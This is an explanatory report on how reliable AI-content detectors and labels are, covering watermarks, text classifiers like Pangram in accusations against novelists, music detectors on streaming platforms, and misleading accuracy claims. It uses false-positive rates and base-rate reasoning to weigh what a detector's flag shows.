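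Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* (2026) concludes that the picture contains a SynthID watermark and so was "either made or edited" with Google's AI tools, which is what a positive reading supports. The verdict also rests on the fact that the picture had circulated since at least February, three months before the march, which would refute the caption even if the watermark reading were wrong.

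Other fact-checks claim more than a watermark can show. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) says the watermark shows that OpenAI's tools "generated" a picture of Britain's home secretary. The watermark alone doesn't show whether the tools made the whole picture or edited a photograph. Full Fact summed up another check with "This video is fake" and cited a watermark as an indication that AI had generated it. That wording also overlooks the difference between generating and editing, and it adds a judgement about deception that no watermark can support.

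Further evidence can justify the stronger wording. When Full Fact examined four videos that appeared to show Muslims praying in British streets, it found SynthID in both the visuals and the audio. A small retouch of real footage would not normally add a watermark to the sound as well. Full Fact's *Fake AI-edited image of Reform UK MP Sarah Pochin circulates online* identifies real photographs of Reform UK politicians that one account had altered, including one in which the supporters' ethnicity had changed. Comparing an edited image with the original shows what the edit changed, which a watermark cannot do.

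The tools' wording can also mislead. GadgetBond's *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone* (2026) reproduces a launch picture in which the result beside a video of a raccoon eating a sandwich reads "This media was made with Google AI". The same sentence would be wrong beside a news photograph that had only been retouched with Google AI. Google's help page says a negative result means that Google's AI did not create or edit the file, but it also says that heavy alteration can make a mark undetectable. "No SynthID watermark found" would be accurate whether the mark was never there or had become undetectable.

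## Writers accused on the strength of a text detector

A novel or an essay rarely carries a watermark that outsiders can check, so people who suspect that one was written by AI usually paste it into a classifier. A review by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, describes users posting the resulting percentages on social media to shame the people they suspect. One especially popular tool is Pangram, an American detector whose maker advertises 99.98 per cent accuracy.

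### From a scan to an accusation

The ghostwriter Sally McGraw sent a writing sample to a prospective client, who told her privately that several detectors had flagged it as machine-generated. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), McGraw says she wrote every word and believes she lost a larger job because of the result. The client told NPR they had based the decision on experience and fit.

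Other accusations begin when a stranger runs a writer's work through a detector. On 21 September 2026 the Canadian-Haitian writer Thélyson Orélien won a French prize for his first novel, *C'était ça ou mourir*. Hours later an anonymous X account claimed that AI had written almost all of it, based on extracts the account's owner had run through Pangram. Yaktu's *Thélyson Orélien nie avoir utilisé une IA pour écrire son roman* (2026) reports that tests circulating in Canada attributed 94 per cent of one text to AI. Orélien denied using AI. Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026) reports that within days the Académie Goncourt removed the novel from the longlist for its own prize and called it "in all likelihood" very largely the product of AI.

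The academy's president told RTL that everything converged, whichever detector one used, but detectors can make the same errors. Orélien's Canadian publisher, Boréal, which dropped him in October, provided a different kind of evidence. Chauvin (2026), in *Affaire Thélyson Orélien*, reports that Boréal confirmed the use of AI. *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026), from Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing software, reports more cautiously that an outside analysis found AI-related markers in the metadata of some files, but that Boréal could not establish how AI had been used. Metadata doesn't depend on prose style, so it adds more than another detector would. Critics had also found plagiarism in Orélien's older texts. That is relevant to his honesty but has little to do with whether AI wrote this novel, and Kalache (2026), in *Monde du livre*, objects that the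 two charges were mixed together.

Publishers and agents now run scans themselves. In November 2026 the agent Sara O'Keefe withdrew *Wild Horse Country*, a first novel by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, after a British publisher's Pangram scan suggested AI use, according to Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026). O'Connor Mertens denies using AI. In a letter to colleagues, reproduced by Schmidt, O'Keefe acknowledges that the author had shown her eleven drafts and a notebook of plans.

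Drafts favour the writer, because faking them would take a chatbot user some trouble, but they are not conclusive. Software that records a writer's keystrokes has a similar limit. 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese summary of a WIRED report, quotes Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, as saying that a person can type out AI text word by word. An honest writer therefore cannot prove that they did not use AI, and how much their drafts should count depends on how strongly the detector flagged the text.

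### The withdrawal of *Shy Girl*

Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025, and Hachette released it in Britain that autumn. Hachette's American edition was due in April 2026 (Publishers Weekly, 2026) or May (The Washington Times, 2026). Readers had been raising concerns about the prose for months. In March The New York Times presented Hachette with evidence of AI use, and a day later the publisher cancelled the American edition. It also stopped selling the British one.

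Spero had run the novel through Pangram, which attributed 78 per cent of the text to AI, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*. The newspaper's own analysis, with several detection tools, found gaps in logic, melodramatic adjectives and an over-reliance on groups of three. The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves* reports that Hachette also investigated and concluded that AI had generated large portions of the book.

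Ballard denied using AI. She told The New York Times that a friend who edited the book had used it without her knowledge, and said she was pursuing legal action.

The 78 per cent was the share of the text that the detector flagged, not the probability that AI was involved. Both sides, including Ballard, agreed that AI had contributed to the text, but they disagreed about who had used it and how much. The score is almost no evidence of who used it (the likelihood ratio is about 1), because the detector would flag the same sentences whoever had pasted them into a chatbot. Drafts from before the edit, or the friend's messages, would be far better evidence.

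Readers' complaints about the writing, the newspaper's list of stylistic habits and the detector score also shouldn't count as independent findings, because detectors respond to style too. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that grouping ideas in threes can contribute to a text being flagged. Ballard's own statement is stronger evidence that AI was used on the book, because she had good reason to deny it, although the statement also shifted the blame to someone else.

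The public took the cancellation as a verdict on Ballard, although a publisher that wants no AI text in its books could cancel without deciding who was responsible. "My name is ruined for something I didn't even personally do," she told the newspaper. The industry consultant Thad McIllroy complained that Hachette had given her no chance to defend herself. He also found it hard to believe that nobody at Hachette had known of the online suspicions when it acquired the book.

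### Predictability tools and trained classifiers

Text detectors owe much of their poor reputation to tools that measure predictability. Such a tool asks a language model how probable each word is, given the words before it, and combines the answers into a figure called perplexity:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here n is the number of words and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Chatbots tend to choose probable words, so the tool treats low perplexity as a sign of AI writing.

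People can write predictably too, and a text is especially predictable to a language model that was trained on it. Callison-Burch thinks this may explain why, in late 2022, a detector reported 98.7 per cent confidence that a machine had written a passage from the science blogger Janelle Shane's 2019 book.

The newer detectors learn from labelled examples. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) describe building one in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They took 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018, before ChatGPT, and had 23 versions of language models rewrite each one. They trained a small language model on pairs of originals and rewrites. Both texts in a pair had the same subject, so the model had to learn differences in the writing. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 1 per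 cent of other human abstracts.

These detectors typically caught 99.9 per cent of a version's rewrites when their training had included rewrites by that version. Four free public detectors, held to the same limit on false positives, missed more than two thirds of each version's rewrites. Two of the four, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, judge text by how predictable it is. A third is a classifier that OpenAI trained to detect text from GPT-2, a 2019 model, so old training data can hurt detection as much as an old method.

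Pangram is also a trained classifier. It divides a text into segments and gives each a probability before producing an overall result, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025).

### How rarely the best tools flag human writing

The case for trusting the best detectors rests on texts that people wrote before chatbots existed, because any flag on those is an error. Nakajima and Mizuno found that Pangram flagged one of 5,000 such abstracts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that a newer version flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither Pangram nor its competitor GPTZero flagged any of 200 human texts of several genres.

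The last column of the table gives the upper limit of the false-positive rate at 95 per cent confidence, calculated the same way as for the image detectors.

| Test | Detector | Human texts | Wrongly flagged | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Pangram 3.3.2 | 5,000 scientific abstracts | 1 | 0.11 per cent |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Pangram 4 | 20,100 web pages, up to 750 words of each | 2 | 0.04 per cent |
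| *Synthetic Sources?* | Pangram and GPTZero | 200 abstracts, encyclopaedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles | 0 each | 1.8 per cent |

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) also found very low false-positive rates for both companies' detectors on essays applicants submitted before ChatGPT's release. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) chose Pangram because it was the only detector in a 2025 benchmark by Jabarian and Imas that could keep false positives to 0.5 per cent without losing accuracy.

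These rates make a flag strong evidence. Pangram caught 93.5 per cent of the abstracts that GPT-5 had rewritten, and its false-positive rate was 0.02 per cent, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 4,700. Even if the false-positive rate is at its upper limit of 0.11 per cent, the ratio is 850, far above the 47.5 of the invented image detector. The claim that detectors are little better than guessing is out of date for old-fashioned human prose of the kinds in the table.

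### Which objections survive

Recent tests support the common objection that detectors fall behind new language models, but the problem is mostly missed AI text. Pangram labelled 79.8 per cent of the rewrites by Meta's Muse-Glimmer "fully human-written", compared with 6.5 per cent of those by GPT-5. Pangram is still about 1,000 times as likely to flag Muse-Glimmer text as human text, because its false positives are so rare. A pass is 0.8 times as likely for Muse-Glimmer text as for human text, so it is almost no evidence either way.

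People can also evade detection on purpose. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) put AI rewrites through "humanisers", programs that disguise AI text, and detectors then caught fewer than 4 per cent. Alexios Mantzarlis, co-founder of the digital-deception outlet Indicator, told the Reuters Institute that Pangram classified as human 86 per cent of the 588 AI texts he had designed to exploit its weaknesses, such as rhyme and archaic language. Such failures are unfair because they favour careful cheats over careless ones, but they give an accused writer little help.

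Spero himself says that Pangram can make mistakes on short texts. PNAS asks for abstracts of no more than 250 words, so Nakajima and Mizuno's result covers passages of roughly that length, not three-sentence posts. When the Reuters Institute submitted a short ChatGPT answer, Pangram correctly labeled it "100% AI generated", with a low-confidence warning. Anyone who posts only the percentage leaves out that warning.

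The objection about mixed human and AI writing has the best recent support. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested detectors on human abstracts that AI had lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64 per cent of the edited abstracts from 2013–15 and 80 per cent of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 per cent respectively. Neither had flagged any of the 2013–15 originals.

These flags are correct if the charge is that AI touched the text, but they are nearly worthless as evidence that AI wrote it. Even a detector that caught every wholly AI-written abstract would be only 1.25 to 1.6 times as likely to flag one as to flag a human-written abstract that had been lightly edited with AI. The same problem applies to *Shy Girl*, because a heavily AI-edited manuscript and an AI-generated one could both produce a high percentage.

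In the study of admissions essays, Pangram's false-positive rate was much higher when "mixed" results counted as AI use. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when mixed results counted and the confidence threshold was lowered. Treating "AI-assisted" as "AI-generated" therefore makes an accusation less reliable than the table suggests.

Nakajima and Mizuno cite earlier research in which detectors flagged non-native speakers of English more often. This is to be expected of tools that measure predictability, because writers with smaller vocabularies use more common words. There is less evidence about current classifiers. If only a tenth of the 5,000 PNAS abstracts had non-native authors, Pangram flagged at most one of those 500, which rules out a flagging rate much above 1 per cent for that group. But these were polished abstracts in a leading journal, so they don't show how often Pangram would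 flag a non-native student's unedited essay.

**Published texts.** Shane's problem seems to affect mainly the older tools. Language models have very probably seen many PNAS abstracts from 2009 to 2018 in training, yet Pangram flagged only one of 5,000.

None of the tests in the table scored whole novels. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that the model card for Pangram 4.1, which describes the product's limits, puts AI translations and reference sections out of scope. Language also makes a difference. In the web study, Pangram 4 caught about 71 per cent of the non-English AI texts. That figure shows how much AI text the detector missed, but not how often it would wrongly flag a literary novel in French.

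The length of a novel changes the calculation in two directions. Suppose a human-written novel has 300 segments and the detector wrongly flags 1 segment in 1,000. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

so a few flagged pages in a long book mean little. A result of 78 per cent would require 234 false flags, which can't happen by independent chance. It could happen if something about the author's style misled the detector on page after page. Scanning the same author's books from before 2022 would test that possibility, where such books exist.

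**Disagreement between detectors.** Schmidt asks why Pangram flagged *Wild Horse Country* when two other detectors had not. Pangram's result may be a false positive, or the other two may have missed AI text, as detectors often do. In the newspaper study, GPTZero labelled as human 108 of 500 articles that an older version of Pangram had labelled AI-generated. It flagged only 10 of 500 that Pangram had labelled human. Who wrote the articles was unknown, so these results don't show which detector was right. In a June 2026 test that NPR describes, Pangram was the most consistently accurate of four detectors on 160 academic papers of known origin. It recognised AI in 37 of 40 papers that combined human and AI text.

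### Screening everyone and testing one suspect

A false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 is nearly negligible for a single text, but a publisher that screens 20,000 human-written submissions at that rate will wrongly flag about 20 writers. At Pangram's measured rate on old abstracts, 1 in 5,000, it will wrongly flag about four.

The share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate. If the detector catches 80 per cent of AI texts, it is 800 times as likely to flag an AI text as a human one.

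| AI-written texts added to the 20,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 20 | 44 per cent |
| 200 | 160 | 20 | 89 per cent |
| 1,000 | 800 | 20 | 98 per cent |

The same 20 people are wrongly flagged in every row, even the last, where a publisher can truthfully say that 98 per cent of its flags are right.

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, ran every submission to its 2026 position-paper track through Pangram and rejected 178 of them, 18.4 per cent, without review. That implies about 970 submissions, of which a detector with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would wrongly flag about one. If Pangram does as well on position papers as on old abstracts, nearly all of the 178 probably contained AI writing. That doesn't show that every author broke the rules, because Pangram readily flags light editing.

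A detector's flag can be much more reliable when the text is already under suspicion. If other evidence puts the chance of AI authorship at 25 per cent, a flag that is 800 times as likely on AI text as on human text raises the probability above 99 per cent. But this holds only if the suspicion has nothing to do with what the detector measures. A fabricated quotation or a chatbot's reply left in the manuscript would meet that condition, but a feeling that the prose sounds like ChatGPT would not, because human writers who sound that way are also the ones a detector is most likely to flag by mistake. If the false-positive rate among such writers were 1 in 10, the ratio would drop from 800 to 8 and the probability to 73 per cent. Nobody has published the real rate for human texts that readers already suspect, which is the rate that matters most in a public accusation.

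An accuser who scans many books and posts the worst result is screening, even though the public sees only one book. If the detector wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 human-written novels, scanning 1,000 of them will turn up one innocent writer to accuse, on average.

Mantzarlis told the Reuters Institute that Pangram is probably solid at scale, such as for estimating how much of a newsroom's output is AI-generated, but that he is "extremely worried about it being used in individual cases". One error in 1,000 barely affects such an estimate, but an editor who uses the same scans to identify individuals could falsely accuse a reporter. Screening a whole staff increases that risk. When a reporter is under suspicion, Mantzarlis suggests comparing the work with their older articles, asking about their writing process and requesting a document history.

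A flag can also lead to something less serious than a public accusation. Neil Clarke edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, where monthly submissions rose from about 1,100 in 2021 to twice that by early 2023. Clarke doesn't run manuscripts through detectors, but thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the findings. "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation," he told NPR. A rejected writer can try another magazine, but that helps less if every magazine uses the same detector, since a style that is falsely flagged once will probably be flagged again.

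In *Why the AI Detection Scandals Will End*, publishing analyst Friedman (2026) expects agents and publishers to score manuscripts routinely before publication, because Pangram is right often enough to be useful to them. Friedman predicts that this will end the public scandals, though it may do so partly by keeping mistakes private. If an agent declines a novel after a scan, the novelist may never learn that there was a score to dispute.

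### Detectors that sell a cure

All these calculations assume a genuine detector. In March 2026, AFP's fact-checkers examined three tools that appear not to be genuine (*Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanise' scam*, The Star, 2026). One of them, JustDone AI, rated a human-written article about the Iran war "88% AI content", offered to remove the traces of AI, and charged up to $9.99 for the cleaned text. TextGuard and Refinely also flagged human writing and tried to charge for fixing it.

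AFP tested the detectors JustDone, TextGuard and Refinely on human-written samples in Dutch, Greek, Hungarian and English, including passages from a 1916 Hungarian classic. They flagged every sample as AI-generated, and did the same with nonsense text. JustDone and Refinely appeared to work even without an internet connection, which suggests their results may be scripted. Debora Weber-Wulff, an academic who has studied detection software, called the tools "scams to sell a 'humanising' tool". JustDone told AFP that its free version uses a lighter model and may be less precise, while TextGuard said its results were accurate "within our technology".

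If a tool flags every text as AI-written, its flag is not evidence that AI wrote a particular text (the likelihood ratio is 1), whatever percentage it reports. Screenshots of its results can still do harm. Pro-government influencers in Hungary circulated JustDone results as proof that AI had written an opposition campaign document.

Search Engine Journal reports that several companies sell both an AI detector and a humaniser. Such a company can earn money from a false positive, which doesn't prove that its detector is fake but is a reason to want independent test results before believing its flags.

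"A detector said it was AI" could therefore refer to a JustDone result with no value as evidence or to a Pangram flag with a likelihood ratio in the hundreds or more on suitable text. Readers can't know how much weight to give the accusation until the accuser names the tool. The version also matters. On 30 September 2026, Pangram retired version 3.3.2, which flagged one abstract in 5,000. Anyone who scans *Shy Girl* today will probably be using a different detector from the one that produced the 78 per cent figure.

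## Platforms that label or demote on a score

A streaming service can act on a detector's flag automatically, thousands of times a day, without anyone first suspecting the musician. Deezer, a French service, has done so since 2025. Wendel (2026), writing for the company in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. Deezer keeps these tracks out of its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, and has also labelled them for listeners since June 2025. It kept more than 42 million tracks out of recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026.

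Deezer's main concern is fraud. AI-generated tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams on the platform, but the company found that up to 85 per cent of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8 per cent across its whole catalogue.

### Deezer's stated error rates

Deezer's detector looks for artefacts, traces that a music generator leaves in the sound and that people usually can't hear. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), the detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made ones. If so, a flag has a likelihood ratio of at least 0.998 ÷ 0.0001, or about 10,000, which is roughly twice the ratio for Pangram's flags on old scientific abstracts.

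These are the company's own figures. Deezer's research director told TechRadar that the 99.8 per cent accuracy figure came from internal tests, and Deezer's *Detect AI music*, a sales page, gives the same limit on false positives without describing a test. Deezer also mentions successful tests with Sacem, the French royalty agency, but publishes no results. Business Recorder's *Deezer launches free AI music detector for users of major streaming platforms* (2026) reports that Sacem signed a deal for the technology in January. The deal counts slightly in the detector's favour, because a paying customer has reason to check a tool first, but outsiders cannot learn from it how often the detector errs.

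Outside testers could measure false flags on recordings released before AI music generators existed, as testers of text detectors did with writing from before chatbots. By the method used earlier for image detectors, they would need about 37,000 such recordings with no false flags to put the upper limit on the false-flag rate at 1 in 10,000. Even that would leave some doubt about current music, which producers may have processed with newer software. For example, a neural codec compresses sound and rebuilds it with the same kind of decoder that some generators use, so it can leave similar artefacts in a human recording.

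According to Michigan Public (2025), Deezer's researchers acknowledged that their detector could identify only songs made with certain AI tools, so people could bypass it. Deezer has since said the detector is better at recognising generators it was not trained on.

### When half of uploads are synthetic

Suppose 90,000 AI-generated and 90,000 human-made tracks arrive on the same day, and the detector catches 99.8 per cent of the AI-generated tracks. The table shows how the result changes with the false-positive rate. The last rate comes from a 2025 experiment, described by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in which the commercial detector IRCAM Amplify wrongly flagged 7 of 150 human songs.

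| False-positive rate | Human tracks wrongly flagged per day | Per year | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent (Deezer's stated limit) | 9 | about 3,300 | 99.99 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 90 | about 33,000 | 99.9 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 900 | about 330,000 | 99 per cent |
| 4.7 per cent (IRCAM Amplify) | 4,200 | about 1.5 million | 96 per cent |

The high base rate makes even a mediocre detector's flags look reliable. With half of the 180,000 tracks AI-generated, a false-positive rate of 4.7 per cent makes fewer than one flag in twenty wrong. If only 1 per cent of the tracks were AI-generated, the same rate would make about four flags in five wrong.

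A higher share of AI tracks does not help human musicians, just as a higher share of AI text did not help the writers whom a publisher's screening wrongly flagged. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent flags 90 of the 90,000 human tracks, however many AI tracks there are.

### Overall accuracy and the individual artist

Overall accuracy combines two kinds of error that harm different people. A detector that is 99.8 per cent accurate on 180,000 tracks makes 360 mistakes a day. All 360 could be AI tracks that it missed, which would do human musicians very little harm, or human tracks that it wrongly flagged. In June, Deezer (2026) explained its 99.8 per cent only in terms of missed AI tracks, so musicians could not use it to judge their own risk of being wrongly flagged. Deezer added the rate of wrongly flagged human tracks in its July announcement.

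The false-positive rate for some kinds of music can also be much higher than the average. If Deezer's detector wrongly flags 9 of 90,000 human tracks in a day, and all 9 belong to a genre that accounts for 900 of those tracks, the rate in that genre is 1 per cent. Deezer does not break its figure down by genre.

The base rate also differs between artists. Even if half of all uploads are synthetic, a track from a band with a long catalogue and a concert history is less likely to be. Suppose 10,000 of the day's tracks come from established artists, and 1 per cent of those are AI-generated. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would correctly flag about 100 tracks and wrongly flag 99. The platform could truthfully say that 99 per cent of all its flags were right, even though about half of its flags on established artists were wrong. At Deezer's stated limit, the detector would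 wrongly flag only one track in this group, so it is important to check that limit independently.

Deezer applies its label to whole albums, which it says reduces errors further. The effect depends on how many tracks must be flagged before an album is labeled, which Deezer doesn't explain. If one were enough, a human-made album of ten tracks would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false label. Requiring two would lower the chance to about 1 in 2 million, provided the errors were independent. But tracks on one album usually share instruments, software and mixing, so a detector that wrongly flags one track may wrongly flag the others too.

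### Musicians who disputed a flag

In June 2026, the German musician André Grafert released 23 covers of songs by the Swedish electronic band Twice a Man under the name Coloured Tears. 凤凰网 reports that a music publicity agency ran them through SubmitHub, a detector aimed at musicians and playlist curators, which flagged all 23 as possibly AI-generated or AI-assisted. Spot checks with three other detectors gave similar results. Grafert says he used only conventional music software. If the errors were independent, even a detector that wrongly flagged one song in ten would almost never flag 23 human songs in a row, so either he used AI or something common to the recordings caused the false results.

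The agency then tested Twice a Man's own recordings from 1982 to 1986. SubmitHub flagged seven of them when given YouTube links and cleared the same seven when given Spotify links. The flags were certainly wrong, because the kind of AI music generator these tools look for did not exist in the 1980s. SubmitHub blamed the poor sound quality of the YouTube files. Poor sound quality could also explain the flags on the covers, but only if the agency tested those from poor copies too.

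A Chinese producer known as 海鲜面 complained in September that QQ Music had labelled several songs as AI. One of the songs is from 2016, so date evidence supports this complaint too. The producer works with Vocaloid, software that sings lyrics in a synthetic voice. A detector could plausibly mistake that voice for a newer AI voice, though nobody has published the reason for the labels.

Other cases depend on how the musicians documented their work. In April the distributor TuneCore questioned whether the American metal band Zao had used generative AI on its record *Pillars*. The band published its recording sessions, and TuneCore let the release go ahead. TuneCore also questioned "Who Can Be Against Me", a song by the Jamaican singer Papa Michigan. In a letter quoted in Jamaica Gleaner's *‘AI false positive becoming more common in music’* (2026), TuneCore cited "indicators" of AI tools trained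 on improperly licensed data but gave no score and named no detector. Michigan posted footage of the studio and the musicians and asked for a human review, but eventually dropped the song so that the album could come out on 14 August.

None of these reports names Deezer's detector, so they are not evidence against its stated error rate, and they don't establish a rate for any other detector. Evon Mullings, who runs the Jamaica Music Society, told the newspaper that wrongful rejections were becoming "increasingly common". That could happen even if detectors were improving, because distributors now screen far more music.

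SubmitHub has a larger but ambiguous set of disputes. Simpson reports in *Nearly 40% of music released last month used AI* that 31 per cent of the artists SubmitHub flagged this year denied using AI, which could mean false positives, concealment or both. SubmitHub has separately claimed that nearly one in three AI creators conceal their use. If that claim rests on the same denials, it is circular, because it assumes that the detector was right about every artist who denied using AI.

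### What may have triggered the flags

Mullings suggested two causes: drum hits that software has aligned perfectly to the beat, and heavy use of the pitch-correction tool Auto-Tune. *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* (Boisvert, 2026) adds drum machines, sequencers and altered vocals, and lists electronic music, darkwave and post-punk among the affected genres. These explanations are plausible because a generator trained on electronic music will reproduce its typical sounds. But they come from reported cases, and nobody appears to have tested them by changing one feature of a song at a time.

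Sound quality is a better-supported explanation for these errors. When researchers in the 2025 experiment changed the sampling rate (the number of measurements per second that a digital recording stores), detectors misclassified some songs that they had previously classified correctly. The YouTube and Spotify results for Twice a Man fit this finding. A distributor that tests the musician's original file should therefore make fewer such errors than a stranger who pastes a link into a detector.

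Listening again is a weak check on the software. In a survey that Deezer commissioned, 97 per cent of people could not distinguish two AI songs from one human song. People also make false accusations without software. When the American musician Lee Neitzel asked 210 strangers to review a remade version of a song from 2010, about a tenth of the responses mentioned AI.

Distributors have reasons to set a low threshold despite these errors. Universal Music Group sued the distributor DistroKid in September 2026, accusing it of spreading infringing recordings and low-quality AI music, which DistroKid denies. A distributor that lets AI music through may therefore be sued by a major record company, while one that rejects a human song usually faces one customer's complaint. King (2026) warns in *Human Enough?* that platforms can treat a detector's estimate as a verdict, even though a score of 93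 per cent human is a strong result. A platform that required 95 per cent would reject a song with that score.

### Accurate signals and misleading labels

A platform can also mislabel a work even when its technical evidence is correct. In May 2024 Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The label relied partly on metadata that editing programs wrote into a file when someone used an AI feature. Photographers complained that it appeared on real photographs after minor retouching. In July Meta changed the wording to "AI info", and in September it moved the label into a menu when AI tools had only edited the image.

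The metadata on those photographs correctly recorded that someone had used an AI tool, but Meta's label implied that AI had made the whole picture. No classifier had misjudged the photographs, so a more accurate detector would not have solved the problem. The vaguer wording "AI info" at least removed that implication.

AI labels on music platforms can also mislead listeners about how a song was made. In September 2026 a Chinese service automatically labelled a song by Huang Tingting "AI-assisted". Her studio said that people had written and sung it, and that AI had only helped to process the arrangement at a late stage. If so, the label was accurate, but listeners took it as a reason to doubt the songwriting. artist.tools' *My track is flagged as AI-generated* describes a badge that does not distinguish between AI mastering (the final adjustment of a recording's sound) and a song made entirely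 by AI. artist.tools copies these classifications from streaming services instead of analysing the audio, so its badge adds no independent evidence to the original label.

A Chinese proposal for a labelling standard would classify music as partly generated, fully generated or undetermined, and would record AI use at each stage, from lyrics to mastering. The "undetermined" category would let a platform label a track honestly when its detector returns a borderline score.

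Other platforms have first asked creators to disclose their use of AI. YouTube began requiring creators to disclose realistic synthetic or altered video in March 2024. TikTok already required labels on realistic AI content, and in May 2024 it began adding them automatically to some uploads with C2PA provenance records. Fortune (2026) describes a similar approach at Spotify, where artists can use "AI Credits" to state how they used AI.

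A disclosure rule misses musicians who use AI without saying so, though it doesn't wrongly flag honest ones. A 404 Media reporter reviewed dozens of tracks for a story about Spotify and saw no disclosure on any of them. Volunteers have started using automated detectors to compile their own lists of suspected AI music, and one volunteer accepted that false positives were "going to happen". A musician who is wrongly listed has to persuade a stranger to correct the error, because Spotify didn't make the decision.

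### From a label to removal

The same kind of flag can have very different consequences, depending on who receives it.

| Consequence | Example | Reported notice or appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Label | QQ Music | Asked for separate audio tracks, then for more proof |
| Label and no recommendations | Deezer | July announcement describes neither |
| No royalties | Tidal, for music it considers fully AI-generated | None described |
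| Refusal before release | TuneCore | Email naming the song, formal appeal |
| Removal after release | Ditto Music | Artist learned that the distributor had flagged the song |

The last row refers to "I Need U" by the independent artist JKLN. *Real artist's song flagged as AI and deleted from Apple Music* (Wieduwilt) reports that Ditto Music removed the song from Apple Music, TikTok and other services, although JKLN says she wrote, recorded and mixed it herself. *The AI Purge Has Begun* (Gouveia, 2026) explains that independent artists cannot upload directly to services such as Spotify and have to pay a distributor. One distributor's decision can therefore affect a song on every service, whereas a label on Deezer affects it only there.

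Deezer's milder measures against flagged tracks can lead to deletion. The company pays royalties on these tracks unless it finds that the streams are fraudulent. But since July 2026 its policy has been to delete AI-generated tracks that people have used for streaming fraud and those that nobody has streamed for six months. The fraud rule requires suspicious listening patterns, which are evidence that doesn't depend on how the music sounds. The inactivity rule has no such safeguard. A wrongly flagged song loses its recommendations, so people are less likely to play it, and Deezer can then delete it for lack of streams.

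A new search filter could make this worse. Deezer plans to let users hide AI-generated tracks and albums, and the artists behind them, before the end of 2026. In an earlier survey for the company, 45 per cent of streaming users wanted to filter out such music. If that many turn the filter on, a false label could hide a musician from nearly half of the people who search for them by name.

An appeal is useful only if someone examines evidence that the detector did not have. Mullings recommends sending video of the recording session, screenshots of the editing software, and the stems (the separate audio tracks for each instrument or voice). Stems alone are weaker evidence than they seem because software can now extract them from a finished song, which may be why QQ Music asked for more. A complete project file with early takes and edits is harder to fake, and an older release of the same recording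 can settle the appeal.

Access to a reviewer can matter as much as the evidence. Zao had used TuneCore for more than ten years but at first could not reach anyone there who could explain the problem, and the band considered releasing the record only on vinyl. TuneCore resolved the case after Zao complained publicly, which works much less well for a musician with no audience. Demotion is even harder to contest, because a musician whose plays fall may not know that a detector was involved.

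## Advertised accuracy and secret methods

Deezer is the only source for its detector's error rates, and many other sellers of AI detectors also advertise figures from their own tests. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, took action over one such figure. Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, had advertised its text detector as 98 per cent accurate.

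### The Workado case

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado told customers that its detector recognised text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and that it had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. Workado had not trained the detector. It used a free model that two Norwegian students had built for a bachelor's thesis and trained only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

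*Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, by the students Sivesind and Winje, lists twelve models, some trained on Wikipedia text. Workado chose one trained only on abstracts. The students measured its accuracy on abstracts at 98.2 per cent, close to the 98.3 per cent in some of Workado's advertisements. The model did much worse on non-academic writing, where its best accuracy on a mix of human and AI texts was 74.5 per cent and it detected only 53.2 per cent of the AI texts. Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday prose but never tested it on such text.

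The published figures allow a rough estimate of how strong a detector's result was as evidence. The table assumes that each test used equal numbers of human and AI texts, and that both figures for non-academic text come from the same test.

| Kind of text | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts | 99.7 per cent | 3.3 per cent | about 30 | 0.003 |
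| Non-academic text | 53.2 per cent | 4.2 per cent | about 13 | 0.49 |

A flag on non-academic text carried less than half as much weight as evidence of AI writing as a flag on an abstract, and a pass was very weak evidence of human writing. A firm using the tool to check a freelancer's copy would have missed nearly half of the AI-written texts.

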